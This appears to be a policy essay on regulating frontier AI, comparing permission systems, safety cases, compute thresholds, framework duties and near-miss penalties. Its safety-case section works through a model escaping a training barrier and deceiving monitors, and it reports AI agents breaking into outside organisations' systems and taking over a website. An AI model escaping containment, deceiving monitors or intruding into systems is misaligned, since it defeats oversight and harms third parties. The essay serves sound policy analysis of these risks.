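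American drug law once left much of this burden with the regulator. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the agency, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data, and each request restarted the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Since 1962 companies have needed the agency's approval before selling a new drug. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are weaker than even the 1938 law because they give no official the power to object to a release.

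The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that a regulator who holds back a safe model delays its benefits, while one who allows a dangerous model may cause permanent harm. A company that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. The developer also decides how much evidence to collect, and it has less reason to test thoroughly if gaps in the evidence count in its favour.

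### The calls to slow down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to this position in stages. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws until June 2026, when Amodei called for a government agency that could block or withdraw models posing unacceptable risks. He compared it to the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines may fly it. In September, Amodei added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work to prevent risks could keep up.

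Amodei (30 November 2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, and proposed five principles for legislation. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* lists them as risk assessments, testing, independent evaluators, limits on rapid self-improvement, and measures to control the pace of development. Authorities could block a model that failed its tests. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones, but Amodei did not ask for an open-ended pause. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* describes a system of checkpoints where a developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before its model could advance.

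OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested something similar, raising the possibility of a limit on how fast the most advanced AI could improve each year. In June 2026, however, OpenAI wanted the federal government's AI testing centre to evaluate models and recommend safeguards but "not to approve or block deployments", according to *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive levels of capability, but it did not say who would enforce this.

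Opponents of a permission system worry that it would help China and the largest American companies. Amodei himself calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait could therefore use up a quarter to a half of that lead if the developer made no other progress during it. Asianet Newsable reports critics' concern that stricter rules could also restrict competition and give established companies more influence over standards.

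These are good reasons to limit a permission system to the few developers whose models might be catastrophic, but weaker reasons to have no system at all, since a lead over China is of little use if the leading model escapes control. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei. They have proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

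### What goes into a safety case

Companies in several dangerous industries meet the burden of proof with a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators to write a safety case for each offshore installation. An operator may not run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends the same method as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

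A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For an AI training run, the main claim might be that the model will not reach any outside computer without someone noticing. The developer could support it with two smaller claims, that a barrier around the training system would stop nearly every attempt to get out, and that monitors would catch most of the rest. Suppose the barrier fails in 1 run in 1,000 and the monitors miss 1 escape in 10. If the two fail independently, an unnoticed escape happens in 1 run in 10,000. But a model clever enough to get through the barrier may also be clever enough to deceive the monitors. If every model that gets through also deceives the monitors, an unnoticed escape happens in 1 run in 1,000. In a good safety case, the developer states which relationship between the failures they assume and why, so a reviewer can challenge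 an assumption that a list of test results would leave hidden.

OpenAI applied the idea to its own training after its agents broke into other organisations' systems. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any of the most advanced reinforcement learning runs. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case and that any of them could veto the run. Managers in charge of training would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, training would pause automatically. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in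 November 2026, said that the company had introduced safety cases.

OpenAI's own managers hold the vetoes, though, whereas an offshore operator has to persuade an outside regulator. A manager who blocks a run may delay a product that the rest of the company is waiting for.

### Do weak measurements make safety cases worthless?

The evidence in a safety case comes largely from tests, and tests of AI have the same weaknesses that prevent a regulator from measuring safety directly. If Stanovsky and colleagues are right that no theory connects a model's test results with its later behaviour, a developer could write a clear, well-organised case for a dangerous model. OpenAI acknowledges that it would be hard to make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new kinds of behaviour emerge as models become more capable.

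Under a permission system, a regulator that cannot tell whether a model is safe can refuse its release, whereas under SB 53 the same uncertainty lets the release go ahead. Safety cases are more credible for a contained training run than for a public release. An engineer can check whether a training system has an internet connection, and attackers can try to break through the barrier around it, but nobody can check how a model will answer every question that a hundred million people might ask it.

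Even in older industries, a safety case can give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had finished its safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that they had missed the key dangers and had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had been flying for over 30 years. A developer that has released ten models without a disaster could easily make the same assumption about the eleventh.

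Regulators also have to decide how much evidence is enough. If they require the standard of evidence used for flight control, no frontier developer can meet it, and the permission system becomes a ban. If they accept the best evidence available, the system becomes a duty to follow a process, backed by the regulator's power to refuse permission. That is still useful because a regulator could reject a developer that had skipped obvious work, but it would let through some dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for.

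A permission system also needs proxies, because the law has to specify when a developer must ask for permission. OpenAI favours perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If the model gives the words that come next the probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*), so a model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because the scores come from the company's internal code.

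### The case for waiting

Legislators who wait may avoid years of enforcing the wrong thing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, discussed this choice as an evidence dilemma. Scott Singer and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, November 2026) that AI changes so quickly that acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies, while acting late could leave society exposed to serious harm.

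Entrenchment is a real danger. American officials had to keep enforcing the supercomputer limits of the 1990s long after experts had called the measure invalid, because Congress had written the controls into law. Until 2026, Amodei also thought the risks were not clear enough for precise regulation, according to The Decoder. He says Claude Mythos Preview, a model from his company that disrupted cybersecurity around the world, helped change his mind. A legislature that waits for such evidence may get it only when a dangerous model exists.

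Singer and colleagues reply that a law can produce the evidence legislators lack, since later laws can draw on what companies disclose under SB 53. This is a strong reply because developers hold most of the evidence and can keep it to themselves, so legislators who wait for it may never see it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German website and turned it into a message board for other agents. Company officials had known about it for weeks and kept it quiet, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (The Business Times).

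Two of Singer's co-authors now have a stake in how the law turns out, since one has moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives developers' reports. The reply also works only if companies disclose something useful. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* notes that the report Newsom commissioned found much of the industry's transparency to be performative. A disclosure duty is likely to end the dilemma sooner if it requires raw test results and not only company summaries.

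In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that companies should try rough safety practices early and improve them, as they do with their products, because mature research on AI risk could easily take decades. He has in mind "if-then commitments", which are promises to add certain safeguards if a model shows certain capabilities. He wants critics to focus less on how rigorous these commitments are and more on how often a company revises them and whether it resolves the questions it has listed as open. That is sensible for a company that wants to learn, but a regulator would need to be more careful, because a developer can also revise its commitments to make them easier to keep.

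### The case for better measurement

Levy and Perl would require developers to prove that a frontier model stays within an acceptable probability of failure. If developers could do this, most of the difficulties with proxies would disappear. Levy and Perl point to aviation, where they say nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under the DO-178 standard.

That record is impressive, but it covers less than it seems to. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software correctly followed a dangerous specification. A regulator can similarly set a precise limit on the wrong kind of failure.

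Proving how a large model will behave is also difficult. Levy and Perl note that the methods for doing so become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of proving that a language model will always start a sentence with a capital letter. This is an NP-complete problem, a type for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Statistical tests avoid that obstacle, but their results can depend on small details. Levy and Perl cite research in which trivial changes to a harmful request made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

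Funding measurement research is still worthwhile, because better measurement would also improve permission systems and proxies. OpenAI has proposed international standards that define what counts as high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems. But measurement research may take many years to succeed, if it succeeds at all, and a legislature has to decide what to enforce in the meantime.

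### What makes a proxy worth enforcing

A legislature comparing possible proxies can ask seven questions about each:

- Would forcing a careless company to satisfy it make a catastrophe less likely? A proxy that only goes along with safety among companies that are already careful does not qualify.
- Can an outsider check it cheaply, without relying on what the company says?
- How much would it cost a company to satisfy the proxy without becoming safer? In Baker's model, companies put their effort wherever the score rewards it.
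- How quickly will new technology make it obsolete?
- What happens to a company that breaks the rule without endangering anyone? A small fine is easier to justify than a ban.
- Does enforcing it tell the regulator something new about the danger?
- Does it take effect before the harm becomes irreversible?

The table applies these questions to a training-compute threshold, a duty to publish and follow a safety framework, and a fixed fine for near misses. The fine covers events such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent's intrusion into an outside system, whether or not anyone was hurt. Courts would not have to estimate how likely a catastrophe was, as they would under Weil's damages for near misses, but the fine may be much too small to reflect the danger. An asterisk marks a contested judgement.

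| | Compute threshold | Framework duty | Near-miss penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal link to harm | Weak by itself, since it mainly selects who is covered | Depends on what the framework promises* | Good if small and large failures share causes* |
| Cheap outside check | Fairly cheap, given access to training records | Cheap for publication, expensive for compliance | Cheap once someone finds the event, which may be hard |
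| Cost of gaming | High for the largest models, but falling | Low, because a company can promise less | Low if a company can hide the event |
| Speed of decay | Fast* | Slow, if companies update their frameworks | Slow |
| Fairness | Good if crossing it brings only paperwork | Good, because the company chose its own promises | Mixed, since careful companies can be unlucky |
| New information | Little | Considerable, if someone audits it | Considerable, unless fear of fines reduces reporting* |
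| Acts before irreversible harm | Yes, as a trigger for other duties | Yes, if the framework can stop a release | Only if a near miss comes first |

### Where the judgements are contested

The dispute over compute thresholds is about how fast they go out of date, which depends on how quickly efficient methods spread beyond the largest developers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These numbers would be reviewed every year, and capability tests would eventually replace the compute threshold. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue, which SB 53's framework duties do not.

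People who study safety frameworks disagree about whether the legal duty changes what companies do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that a legislature could specify a risk report that would be hard to game. He observes that Anthropic wrote one framework for SB 53 and keeps another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, "for real". OpenAI (2026) similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and European law, but calls its separate Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices beyond current legal requirements.

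A company that can be fined for breaking its promises has good reason to put only its firmest ones in the legal document, so having two documents is not necessarily a sign of bad faith. But the duty then does less good, because the law enforces precautions the company was already sure of taking. The duty would have a stronger effect if a regulator set minimum standards, as the New York bill S10456 would require.

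Penalties for near misses can also discourage developers from reporting them, which deprives the regulator of the information it needs to enforce the penalties. In American aviation, a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. An AI law could similarly impose a small fine or none for a near miss that a developer reports promptly, and a very large fine for concealing one. Developers would have somewhat less reason to prevent near misses, but the regulator would hear about more of them. That tradeoff seems worthwhile while so little is known about how AI systems fail.

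A weak proxy does less damage if companies remain liable for harm even when they comply with it. Amodei says, in a passage thezvi quotes, that obeying AI legislation should not protect a company from lawsuits. If compliance did protect companies, the legislature would be relying entirely on the proxy to track the danger.

### If catastrophe is likely, or remote

If a catastrophe is unlikely in the next decade or two, near-miss penalties and framework duties both look better than compute thresholds, because there is time for small failures to happen first and for regulators to learn from them. A near-miss penalty costs nothing to a company that has no incidents. A framework duty costs little and produces information every year. A threshold would still help spare small companies, but it would need frequent updating to deal with a distant danger.

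If a catastrophe is likely within a few years, the priority is to act before irreversible harm occurs. The threshold then ranks first, because officials can apply it before a model exists and it can trigger a requirement to get permission. A framework duty ranks second if a regulator can reject a weak framework. Near-miss penalties rank last because the warning may arrive too late, although a duty to report near misses remains valuable. The ranking also depends on whether smaller failures of the same kind would precede the catastrophe, because the penalties could help only if such failures occur first, whether the danger is close or distant.

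The choice between enforcing a proxy and refusing permission depends even more on the probability of catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Refusing permission until developers show safety would halve its annual probability but delay benefits worth $50 billion a year. A framework duty would cost $50 million a year and reduce the probability by 1%.

| Annual chance of catastrophe | Net benefit of framework duty | Net benefit of refusing permission |
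|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −$0.04 billion | −$49.5 billion |
| 0.1% | +$0.05 billion | −$45 billion |
| 5% | +$4.95 billion | +$200 billion |

The framework duty is worth its cost above an annual chance of 0.05%, and refusing permission becomes the better choice at about 1%. This result depends heavily on how well frameworks work. If the duty cut the chance by only 0.01%, it would be worth its cost only once the annual chance reached 5%, when refusing permission would already be far better. Someone who thinks frameworks have little effect therefore has little reason to support them at any level of risk, except for the information they produce.

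Nobody knows the real probability, and that uncertainty alone does not make the middle option safe. A legislator should average the estimates, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is to be right. If she thinks 0.1% and 5% are equally likely to be right, the average is 2.55%, and she should refuse permission. If she gives 5% only a one in ten chance of being right, the average is 0.59%, and she should choose the framework duty.
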